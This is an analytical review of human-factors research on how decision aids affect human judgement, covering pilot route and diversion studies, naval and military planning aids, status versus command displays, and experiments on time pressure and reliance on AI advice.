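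One remedy would be to hold the suggestion back until the person has thought about the problem. The results from the pilots offer little support for this, since three in the request group chose the poor route to San Antonio, almost as many as in the automatic group. But pilots in the request group didn't have to think first, and one of them asked for a route on that flight after only a brief look at the weather. On the Portland flight, another pilot in the group looked at the radar, said he wanted to go north, and only then asked. He accepted the suggested route because it was "about what I would have in mind".

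Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the remedy more directly in *Weasel*, a paper named after a tool for military planners. The tool listed the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, based on the planner's assumptions about the enemy's position, resources and habits. Eighteen members of the American armed forces each worked through three scenarios using three methods. In one method, they saw Weasel's list before making their own. In the other two, they made their own list first, then either chose between the two lists or revised theirs after seeing Weasel's.

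In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. Five planners made the same omission, and four of them had made their own lists first. Hayes and colleagues concluded that thinking first had not helped, unlike in the flight-planning research. But two of the three methods had planners make their own lists first, so about 12 of the 18 planners would have done so, and four out of five is close to what we would expect if the order made no difference. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper also gives the number who repeated the omission as three in one place and five in another.

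Three of the five planners who copied the error were experts, and the study had only five experts. Experience evidently did not reliably prevent copying. Weasel mainly helped the less experienced planners, whose scores improved enough with it that they no longer differed significantly from the experts' scores.

Even when the list was incomplete, the average quality of the planners' work didn't fall. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list is a less dangerous error than a risky route. A planner who spots the gap can add the missing items and keep the rest, whereas a pilot who follows the wrong route has nothing else to fall back on. Neither experiment tested critiquing systems, which wait for a person's plan and then comment on it.

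### Telling people what is happening or what to do

A decision aid can also give a partial answer. A status display shows the system's state, while a command display shows what to do. For example, a status display might show a pilot that he is flying too fast, and a command display might show an instruction to reduce power.

Andre and Wickens (1992) compared status displays with command displays in *Compatibility and consistency in display-control systems*. Participants performed a flight control task while responding to one to four indicators of either type, and those with status displays did better. Andre and Wickens attributed this to the extra work of reading a command, which requires people to "traverse the display processing stages in the reverse order". Someone who reads "reduce power" and wants to know why has to work back from the action to the state of the aircraft, while "too fast"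 gives them the state, so they can go straight on to the action.

This is the difference between backward and forward reasoning in a task that takes seconds. But the extra work arises only if the person wants to understand the command. A pilot who obeys it without interpreting anything may respond sooner. The argument for status displays therefore depends on how often the command is wrong, or how often the pilot will later need to know the reason for it.

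In an aircraft identification task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave some people information about an aircraft's status and others a recommendation. The aid's errors hurt performance more among people who received recommendations.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in conditions closer to real flying. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft encountered icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine a command display. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with the type of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

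Icing is a hard test because a pilot on approach has little time and the right response depends on where the ice is. The pilot needs to lower the nose and add power if ice makes the wing stall, but generally needs to do nearly the opposite if it makes the tailplane stall. A wrong indication shown with high confidence can lead the pilot to make the stall worse.

Accurate information helped the pilots with either type of display, but inaccurate information left them worse off than pilots who had no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid will be perfectly reliable.

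But a wrong status display did harm too. It also gives the pilot an answer, though about what is wrong rather than what to do. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and while choosing he has another chance to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should. If he believes the display, though, he will reason forward from a false fact and carefully work out the correct response to a problem the aircraft doesn't have.

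This may also explain why familiarity mattered. A pilot who has flown in a type of icing before knows how the aircraft should feel and can compare that with the display, much as the fire officer noticed that a burning house was too quiet. In unfamiliar icing, a pilot has little to rely on except the display.

### A naval aid built around status displays

The US Navy took up the distinction in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which was prompted by two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft that hit it with two missiles, and in 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the programme's decision aid in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. It was meant for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who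 together decide whether to fire.

Hutchins and colleagues built the aid from status displays, citing Andre and Wickens in support. They reasoned that an officer whose screen told him to engage an aircraft would want to work through the reasons himself before giving the order. Zhang and colleagues made the same objection to recommendations almost three decades later. Hutchins and colleagues also cited Crocoll and Coury to argue that an officer must be able to verify a recommended action because the consequences are so severe. Officers who tried early versions had also asked to see the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

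One part of the screen showed how an aircraft's speed, altitude, course and range had changed, and marked the distance from which it could fire. The designers wanted officers to recognise a familiar pattern at a glance, as Klein's fire commanders did. Previously, officers had to remember earlier readings and compare them with the current ones, which is difficult under stress. Another part of the screen compared the aircraft with typical threats and typical non-threats.

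Another panel listed the evidence that the aircraft was a threat, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it was one. It could do the same for the possibility that the aircraft was harmless. Hutchins and colleagues expected this to stop officers from settling on an early idea and ignoring evidence against it. They cited earlier research in which army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when their displays made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were. The flight-planning tool had nothing like this, and its map showed pilots a forecast but not how far the storms might stray from it.

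But the aid also displayed its own verdict on whether each aircraft was a threat. This usually counts as status information because it doesn't recommend an action, but it answers most of the question for an officer deciding whether to fire. If he reads "threat" before he has looked at the aircraft's behaviour, he is in much the same position as the pilots who received a route automatically. The evidence panel would help him check the verdict, but he would still be starting from the computer's answer.

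The aid did name actions in one place. In earlier experiments, crews under heavy load had often forgotten to take defensive measures or follow the rules of engagement, so the new aid listed the actions that the ship's own orders called for, such as issuing a warning or jamming a radar. Each action had a bar showing the earliest and latest range at which it would work, and a moving pointer showed the aircraft's current range. This let an officer see the command and the reason for it together. Hutchins and colleagues hoped this would remind officers of their plan without giving them a "checklist mentality".

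St. John, in *Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, investigated whether such a list should be the same for every aircraft or tailored to each type. A tailored list puts less clutter on the screen, but it can be right only if a person or a computer has classified the aircraft correctly. If the aircraft is misclassified, the officer sees actions meant for a different type.

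Experienced officers made significantly better decisions with the TADMUS aid. This is little evidence for status displays in particular, because the aid also had a clearer layout, reminders, alerts and quick access to information that officers otherwise had to ask a colleague for. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

### What a choice can hide

Counting people's choices can show that a display or suggestion affects what they do, but not how. If pilots with a display that gives wrong commands handle icing worse than pilots without one, and the researchers have controlled for other differences, the display is the likely cause. But one pilot may have obeyed it without thinking, while another may have felt that something was wrong and then decided the display must be right. The first pilot needs a reason to check the display, while the second needs a reason to trust his own judgement.

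In the Portland flight, for example, one pilot decided to go north and then asked the computer for a route, while another saw the computer's suggestion before doing anything else. Both count as having chosen the computer's suggestion. Only the recordings of what they said show that the first had already settled on a direction and the second had not. Even the first pilot reasoned forward only about which way to go, because he left the exact path to the computer and then checked it.

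Recording what information people open doesn't show how they reason about it. On the flight to San Antonio, all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar, so the groups were identical by that measure. But according to Layton and colleagues, the pilots who had received a suggestion reasoned less, or not at all, about whether the forecast might be wrong. They based this on what the pilots said, and a pilot may have considered the risk silently. Drawing a route leg by leg may also have given the sketching group more chances to mention it.

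The sketching group also had to zoom in on the storms to draw a route, while the automatic group could accept a route without zooming in. The suggestion may have kept the automatic group from thinking about the forecast, or they may never have seen the part of the map that would have made them think about it. A fairer test would show them the same close-up along with the suggested route. If they still ignored the forecast's uncertainty, the suggestion would be the more likely cause.

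The recordings show in detail how several pilots came to reject the western alternative to the poor route to San Antonio. But only the comparison with the sketching group can show what those pilots would have done without the suggestion, and the difference there was three pilots.

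## What did 32 airline pilots do with recommendations, with continuous support and with neither?

A 2024 simulator study by Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations with continuous support, meaning a decision aid that runs during normal operation and flags relevant facts without proposing an answer. In the main results, pilots who received only recommendations were more likely to choose a poor airport when the tool recommended it than pilots who had a plain table of airports and no recommendation. They were also no faster than pilots who received only continuous support. No other study has tested so directly whether the two kinds of help lead people to reason differently, but the groups were small, and some of the most important comparisons were inconclusive.

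### The interviews behind the study

Zhang, Storath and colleagues sketched the idea of continuous support after informal talks with pilots and industry experts. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), they then interviewed eight professional pilots for feedback. The pilots averaged more than 10,000 flying hours. Each first described a difficult diversion, then watched a demonstration of two mock-up tools over a video call. One tool ranked airports using criteria the pilot entered when an emergency occurred. The other ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a storm near an airport, without ranking anything.

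The pilots said they start preparing for a diversion long before they need one. They load extra fuel if the forecast at the destination is bad, and during the flight they keep checking that their plan B still works. "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs," one said. A tool that appears only in an emergency doesn't help with this preparation, and it would be unfamiliar to pilots when they needed it. Another pilot, who had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, doubted that colleagues would be open to a system they saw only during diversions.

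Even so, five of the eight preferred the tool that ranked airports, and only two preferred the hints. Five said they would like a combination. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier progress report on the same mock-ups, had instead suggested that pilots favoured unobtrusive hints. Neither result is strong evidence. Half of the pilots in the 2023 interviews didn't notice a big difference in what the two tools did, and much of the preference for the ranked version was due to its tidier screen. These pilots had also only watched the tools being used.

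Five of the eight pilots said they would make their own decision before consulting such a system. Other pilots had the chance to do so in the simulator study.

### What each group saw

The 32 pilots in the simulator study worked for four German airlines, and all but two were first officers. They had a median of 2,500 flying hours, and ten had never flown a diversion. Each sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the decision aid on a tablet beside it.

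Every version of the aid had the same map and the same table of nearby airports, with details such as runway conditions, weather, flight time and fuel remaining on arrival. The versions differed in what they added to the table and when the pilot could see it.

| Group (eight pilots each) | During normal flight | Once something had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No table | Plain table, nearest airport first |
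| Recommendations | No table | Table sorted by score, up to three airports recommended, problems highlighted |
| Continuous support | Table with problems highlighted | Nearest airport first, highlights adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | Table with problems highlighted | Same as the recommendations group |

The tool highlighted a value in yellow if it barely met a requirement and in red if it failed it. In the continuous version, the highlights changed when the pilot entered the type of emergency. For example, a 16-knot crosswind is no great concern on a normal landing but might be critical with one engine, so the tool would highlight it only after an engine failure.

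Zhang and colleagues call the system AI, but it used no machine learning. The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is an airport's subscore on one criterion, such as fuel or runway length, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. A shortfall lowered a subscore more than an equal surplus raised it. If the pilot requires 30 minutes of fuel on arrival, an airport that would leave 20 minutes loses more points than one that would leave 40 minutes gains. The formula therefore tends to favour an airport that meets every requirement over one that is excellent in some respects and inadequate in others. Pilots could edit the criteria, and the scores changed during the flight.

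The researchers argue that the tool uses so many criteria that a pilot can't see why an airport came first, just as if a neural network had chosen it. The tool seems a fair substitute for a neural network in a study of how people treat an answer on a screen. But they planned its mistakes, so the study can't show how often a real system would make them.

### Three flights

Four other pilots helped refine the scenarios in a focus group. The researchers wanted one recommendation that pilots would accept, one they would dislike, and one that looked good but wasn't.

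On the first flight, from Geneva to London, an engine failed during the climb. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with excellent facilities. The researchers added a crosswind at Geneva to make returning there less attractive. They wanted the first recommendation to be good so that pilots would begin to trust the tool, as they would trust a real one that was usually right.

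The second was the heart attack between Tenerife and the mainland, for which the tool recommended Casablanca. The focus group had said they would rather stay in Europe, either by going to Faro or by returning to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance to the recommendation.

The third scenario came from the experience of one of the pilots in the 2023 interviews. An airliner from Sharm El Sheikh is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport. The tool recommends Hanover, the usual alternate for Hamburg, which has good ground connections to it. But every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and Hanover soon fills up. The interviewed pilot had landed at an airport along the route instead, because circling over Hanover could have used up the fuel needed to go anywhere else.

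The formula ignored traffic, but the focus group brought it up without prompting. To make Hanover more tempting, the researchers gave Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse weather. They told pilots who asked about their airline's preference that it was Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. They had also warned every pilot that the tool ignored anything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight.

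### Where the pilots' options came from

The pilots thought aloud, which gave the researchers 96 decisions to analyse. Two of them coded four transcripts independently and agreed on a scheme, and the first author then coded the rest. They recorded which airports each pilot considered and how the pilot chose among them. The counts for the first and third flights were:

| Flight | Airports the pilot considered | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous | Both |
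|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | First few in the table | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| | Only the first in the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | Options of the pilot's own | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Airport closure | First few in the table | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| | Only the first in the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Options of the pilot's own | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

*Some pilots did more than one of these, so the columns can add up to more than eight.*

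After the engine failure, all eight pilots in the recommendations group started from the airports the tool suggested, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own. The researchers had predicted this difference. It also suggests that the interviewees who expected to decide first and consult the tool afterwards may have been optimistic.

The case for continuous support is weaker when compared with the plain table, because four of the eight baseline pilots also came up with their own options. The top of the table also showed the tool's answer in the recommendations group, but in the other two groups it showed only the nearest airports, which a pilot with a failed engine might well look at first without any tool.

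Continuous support had its clearest effect in the medical emergency. Pilots who had used the table while cruising had often already decided where to go if they needed to land quickly. When the passenger fell ill, they carried out that plan, and those who also received a recommendation could treat it as confirmation. Pilots who had only recommendations were more likely to take the first airport and check whether anything was wrong with it. Those with the plain table tended to look through several nearby airports.

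When Hamburg closed, these preparations helped little because the pilots had prepared for an urgent landing. Nearly all of them came up with options, mostly by asking what the airline preferred or by looking for familiar airports. Most pilots who received recommendations also considered the recommended airports.

By this measure, all eight pilots in the recommendations group did some forward reasoning in the closure scenario, yet six of them chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. The measure may be part of the problem, because it counts asking the airline as coming up with one's own options. An airport that the airline names is also someone else's answer, and Hanover was on the airline's list. Producing an alternative is also different from noticing what is wrong with the recommendation. Several of Layton and colleagues' pilots had the same difficulty on the flight to San Antonio.

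### Who chose Hanover?

Zhang and colleagues measured overreliance by counting the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic. Any pilot who asked about traffic, or planned to ask air traffic control, learned that Hanover was running out of room. None of the pilots who had considered traffic went there.

| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Considered traffic | Relative risk against baseline (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
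|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 |

The relative risk is the share of pilots in a group who made the mistake, divided by the share in the baseline group. Six in eight divided by one in eight gives a relative risk of six. The intervals are very wide. A relative risk of one would mean no effect, and the interval for recommendations runs from slightly below one to 39.

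Only the difference between recommendations and baseline was statistically significant, and its significance depended on some choices in the analysis. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase in mistakes. That was reasonable because they had designed the recommendation to be poor, and a two-sided test would still give a p-value of about 0.04. But they did not correct for making three comparisons with the baseline, and a simple correction raises the one-sided p-value to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more baseline pilot had chosen Hanover, the uncorrected p-value would have been about 0.07.

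The comparison between recommendations and continuous support matters more for designers, but the evidence on it is weak. Six pilots in one group chose Hanover, compared with four in the other. If the two versions made no difference, a gap that large in the predicted direction would still occur by chance about three times in ten.

In a dissertation that draws this work together, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) concludes that pilots with continuous support were more likely to think beyond the limits of the system than those with recommendations alone. The most direct sign of this is how many thought of traffic, which was three pilots with continuous support and two with only recommendations. The group with both did better, at five, but so did the baseline group.

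The baseline pilots also do less well when judged by whether they considered traffic. Seven of them avoided Hanover, but two of those seven chose Berlin because it was closer and never considered traffic. That leaves five baseline pilots who considered it, compared with two who received recommendations. If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

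The differences within the recommendations group are more suggestive. Three of its eight pilots ignored the recommended airports in this scenario, including the only two in the group who thought of traffic. All five who looked at the recommendations went to Hanover. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that forward reasoning helps people think of what a system leaves out. They may be right, but the pilots chose whether to look, and those independent enough to ignore the tool may also be more likely to think of traffic. At least three pilots in the group with both kinds of help looked at recommended airports and still thought of traffic.

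The other two scenarios provide almost no evidence about overreliance. After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots went to Charles de Gaulle. In the medical emergency, 31 went to Casablanca, including seven of the eight in the baseline group. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but the extra ten minutes to get there outweighed that preference. The researchers had wanted to see what pilots do with a recommendation they dislike, but hardly anyone disliked this one enough to go elsewhere. The finding on overreliance therefore rests on one decision by each pilot.

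The Hanover decision always came last, after the pilots had seen two sensible recommendations. In an online experiment that Zhang also describes, 47 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. They became more likely to follow its mistakes as they worked through 50 tasks, even when the researchers spread the tasks over ten short sessions. The pilots made only three decisions, but those with recommendations might have been more careful about Hanover if it had come first.

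### A red cell is also advice

Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although this support was meant to leave the decision to them. The tool's colours may partly explain this. Several airports in the closure scenario, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking conditions of "medium to good", which the tool marked in red even though they are acceptable.

Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour, and either remarked briefly that the runway was fine or didn't mention it. Many pilots with highlights also considered the runway fine but found the red hard to ignore. One with continuous support said she had looked at Hanover because red "doesn't look so good" to her. Three pilots in her group looked for airports without highlights.

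A highlight is a kind of status display, but a row of red cells under Berlin and none under Hanover comes close to a recommendation. A highlight can also mislead even when it is accurate, as it did here: the runways were wet, but the designers gave that too much importance.

The highlights also make the study's one significant result harder to interpret. The recommendations version included highlights, while the baseline had neither highlights nor recommendations, so the extra pilots who went to Hanover may have been following the tool's ranking, avoiding the red at Berlin, or both. The best way to isolate the effect of recommendations is to compare pilots who had only continuous support with those who had continuous support and recommendations. Both groups used the same table and highlights during normal flight, but only the second received recommendations in the emergency. Four pilots in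 the first group and three in the second chose Hanover, so there is no sign that recommendations made this mistake more common among pilots who already had continuous support, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

### Were recommendations any faster?

The researchers had expected continuous support to make decisions better but slower. They started timing only when the pilot turned to the tool for the emergency.

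After the engine failure, all three groups with AI help were faster than the baseline group. On average, pilots with recommendations alone took 85 seconds less, those with continuous support alone 99 seconds less, and those with both 119 seconds less. Zhang and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. Under the usual, stricter threshold of 0.05, the reduction from recommendations alone would not be significant (p = 0.066), but the other two would be.

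In the medical emergency, pilots with both recommendations and continuous support were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, a difference that again met only the lenient standard (p = 0.073). There were no other notable differences, and the groups with the plain table, recommendations alone and continuous support alone took similar amounts of time. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and the four groups did not differ.

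Pilots given only recommendations were no faster than those given continuous support, and in the first two scenarios they were slightly slower, though not significantly. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally fast, because with eight pilots in each, a real difference of more than a minute in either direction could have gone undetected after the engine failure.

The proposed explanation is that checking the recommended airport used up the time pilots saved by not having to find one. A pilot who has already settled on Casablanca for an emergency has little left to check when the tool recommends it, while one who hasn't thought about it has to look at the runway, the weather and the fuel before agreeing. This fits what the pilots said aloud in the medical emergency, and it would explain why those who had already prepared decided faster there with recommendations.

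Two other explanations are possible. Pilots with continuous support had used the table before the emergency, so they were already familiar with it, while the others were opening it for the first time in that flight. The pilots with continuous support had also done some of the work before the emergency began. Moving work from an emergency to a quiet stretch of cruise helps, but it isn't the same as making the decision easier. Giving one group the plain table during normal flight and recommendations afterwards would have shown how much of the gain came from the highlights and how much from having had time to look.

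Checking a recommendation doesn't always take up all the time it saves. After the engine failure, recommendations alone probably saved time compared with the plain table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two emergencies differed because of how many airports the pilots compared. With an engine out, they weighed several in detail, and the tool could speed that up. In the medical emergency, they mostly checked the nearest airport, which takes little time with any table. No one measured how long the pilots spent checking, so this explanation is inferred from total times and from what the pilots said.

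### What the pilots wanted from the tool

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the tool's greatest benefit was putting a lot of information in one place, which even the plain table did. Today they have to collect it from several sources, and at some airlines they fill in a similar table by hand as they work through FOR-DEC. One pilot said that FOR-DEC could take hours, "but you only have fuel for half an hour". Seven of the eight pilots in the earlier interviews had also most valued having the information ready. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz of the German Aerospace Center took a similar view in their work on airliners flown by a single pilot, suggesting that a system that automatically supplies relevant facts could spare the pilot from gathering and combining them.

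If gathering facts is the hard part of a diversion, a recommendation helps most with the easier part. But more information isn't always better. Six pilots complained that the table was overwhelming, and 14 said that recommendations or a ranking helped them concentrate on good options. The same number said that the highlights quickly showed them an airport's limitations.

Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some of the objectors felt that the tool was taking over. One imagined his reaction as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another wanted to know where an instruction to fly to Berlin had come from before following it. A baseline pilot, who had never used the recommendations, predicted that people would want to question the computer, decide for themselves and use everything at once, and would "need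 ages to figure it all out". The researchers explained the decision times in a similar way.

Other pilots saw no threat to their authority, since monitoring and questioning automated systems is already part of their job. Four also pointed out that a machine can make up for human weaknesses, because it doesn't overlook things under time pressure and might draw attention to a good airport that the crew doesn't know well.

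All the pilots accepted the highlights, although seven insisted that the highlights had to make sense. One pilot with continuous support said he felt that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". But the highlights had made some pilots hesitate about Berlin for no good reason, so pilots' comfort with a form of help doesn't reliably show whether it influences them.

Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what a figure in the tool included, such as whether the flight time allowed for the approach or the fuel figure counted the final reserve. Only three wondered why the tool had recommended a particular airport. Explanations of AI systems usually address why a system recommended something, but these pilots already had their own decision in mind and needed to know whether the numbers fitted it.

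When the tool left out an airport they liked, some pilots edited its criteria to relax a requirement they thought unimportant, then looked at the ranking again. Most who brought the airport to the top this way took it as confirmation, which is a little circular, since they had changed the criteria to get that result. One pilot couldn't get his favourite recommended whatever he changed, so he reconsidered his choice. The recommendation was useful to him because he already had a choice to compare with it. Zhang and colleagues drew on such cases to propose a broader design approach, process-oriented support, in which recommendations are optional and come late.

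### One pilot in a cockpit built for two

Airliners have two pilots, and much of their training is about working together. The researchers tested pilots alone because recruiting pairs would have been much harder and because they were interested in future cockpits that may have only one pilot. The study doesn't show whether a second pilot would have been more likely to remember the traffic at Hanover or to agree with the first pilot or the tablet.

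The pilots also lacked some of their usual maps and performance calculators, and they could consult the airline and air traffic control only in a rudimentary way. They announced a destination but did not have to fly there. On a real flight, a crew heading for Hanover would probably have learned about the congestion from a controller, and the final step of FOR-DEC would have prompted them to reconsider. The harm from the mistake would depend on how late they found out and how much fuel they had left by then.

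The evidence on the pilots' reasoning came mainly from what they said aloud, and the researchers acknowledge that this can miss less conscious ways of using the AI's help. The researcher who coded most of the transcripts had also designed the tool, and would often have been able to tell from the pilots' comments which version they were using.

Researchers can then interpret the same behaviour differently in different groups. After the engine failure, three pilots with both kinds of help considered only the tool's top recommendation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have matched the impression these pilots had formed during normal flight, which would make their reasoning forward. When pilots in the recommendations group started from the first airport in the medical emergency, the researchers took this as a sign of backward reasoning. Both interpretations are plausible, but they depend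 partly on knowing which version each pilot had. To test them, the researchers would have needed to ask the pilots which airport they had in mind before the recommendation appeared.

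## Does time pressure make people lean more on the machine's answer?

People usually agree with a machine's advice more often when they are hurried, but a short deadline can also make them ignore it. The effect seems to depend on whether they see the machine's answer before forming their own. Those who do tend to follow it more when time is short, while those who have already answered tend to keep their answer if they get little time to reconsider.

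There were good reasons to expect time pressure to make people rely on the machine's answer more, and good reasons to expect the opposite. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people who see a number before making an estimate start from it and adjust until they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried person who starts from the machine's answer should stop sooner and end up closer to it. But reading a recommendation also takes time. The fire officers in Klein's interviews made most of their decisions in under a minute, and an officer who already has a workable plan could reasonably ignore a screen he would have to stop and read.

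Researchers often use "reliance" to mean three different things: ending up with the machine's answer, accepting it without checking, and having no answer of one's own beforehand. Only the third distinguishes backward from forward reasoning.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

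The researchers scored how far each person's estimate had moved towards the AI's:

reliance = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|)

Suppose a pathologist's estimate is 40 per cent on her own, the AI's is 60, and hers is 50 in the second round. Her score is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

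The pathologists did not accept wrong advice more often under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which a pathologist's estimate started on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, and then moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, and the researchers concluded that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But the errors varied so much in size that, with only 19 in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

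Moving towards the AI's answer was mostly sensible. With the AI's help and a ten-second limit, the pathologists were off by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone with no time limit.

The reliance score could also have increased without pathologists relying more on the AI. A pathologist who judged the same image twice without AI would probably give two different answers, so even someone who ignored the AI would score above zero. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more, which would raise the score further. The experiment did not measure this variation, because no group judged the images twice without AI.

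Experience made a bigger difference than the time limit. The researchers sorted participants into four bands by years of experience, from under five to over 15, and the score fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. The difference in score between the least and most experienced participants was thus about three times the effect of the time limit.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that the pathologists followed the AI more when it shared their own earlier mistake, but that the countdown weakened this tendency. One possible explanation is that hurried pathologists more often started from the AI's number, so its fit with their own view mattered less. Another is that their first estimates were a poorer guide to what they thought two weeks later.

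### Keeping or changing a first answer

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people online whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and participants gave their own answer. Immediately afterwards, they saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and could change theirs. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

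Participants changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 per cent after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but also point out that hurried people had more mistakes to correct. Their averages imply that first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time after two seconds and 68 per cent after ten. In both conditions, the number of changed answers was a little under half the number of wrong first answers. Hurried people therefore probably changed more answers because they disagreed with the system more often, not because they were much readier to accept its advice.

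Participants could not check the system's answer because the photographs were no longer visible, but they could go by their own confidence. People who had said they were guessing switched to the system's answer in 30 per cent of trials when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong, while those who had been certain switched in 6.7 per cent of trials either way. Time pressure didn't significantly increase the number of system errors they accepted, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase.

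Even with the system's help, participants who had two seconds were right 77.6 per cent of the time. They would have scored 92.3 per cent by copying all of its answers, so they relied on it too little. In a preliminary experiment with an easier set of faces, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look, but not how long they could think about the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. Participants first observed the problem and gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. The effect of shortening the observation period differed by task. Participants generally stayed with their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision.

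This supports the prediction that hurried people ignore advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer needs a reason to abandon it, and under a short deadline she may not find one. If she doesn't, she keeps her own answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### When the advice comes first

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared showing people an AI's advice before and after they answered. In their main experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules for which medicine treats what. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation with the puzzle, others answered first and could then revise, and a smaller group had no help. Another group got a random mixture of all three. Half of the participants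 saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, but they could keep working after that.

Each puzzle had two medicines that worked, one of which treated more of the symptoms. The AI recommended the better one 60 per cent of the time, the worse one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent.

| When people saw the advice | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
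|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After answering | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |
| Never | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |

*The score gives one point for the better medicine and half a point for the inferior one.*

Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the timer significantly increased how often they followed bad advice, by 18 points. The increase was only 8 points among those who answered first, as would be expected if having their own answer gave them some protection. But the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

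People can check a recommendation and still miss a better option. A participant who tested the inferior medicine against the symptoms would have found that it worked. She had to look at the other medicines to discover the better one, and a timer makes it tempting to stop once the recommendation has passed the test.

Even so, under the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who answered before seeing it, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Swaroop and colleagues concluded that showing advice first gave the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure, at least for these puzzles.

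An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, did not find that they followed bad advice significantly more often under time pressure. The timer appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and people who had worked with it kept up the faster pace after it was gone. Rosbach et al. and Hua et al. also tested the same people with more and less time, so a similar carryover may have led them to underestimate the effect.

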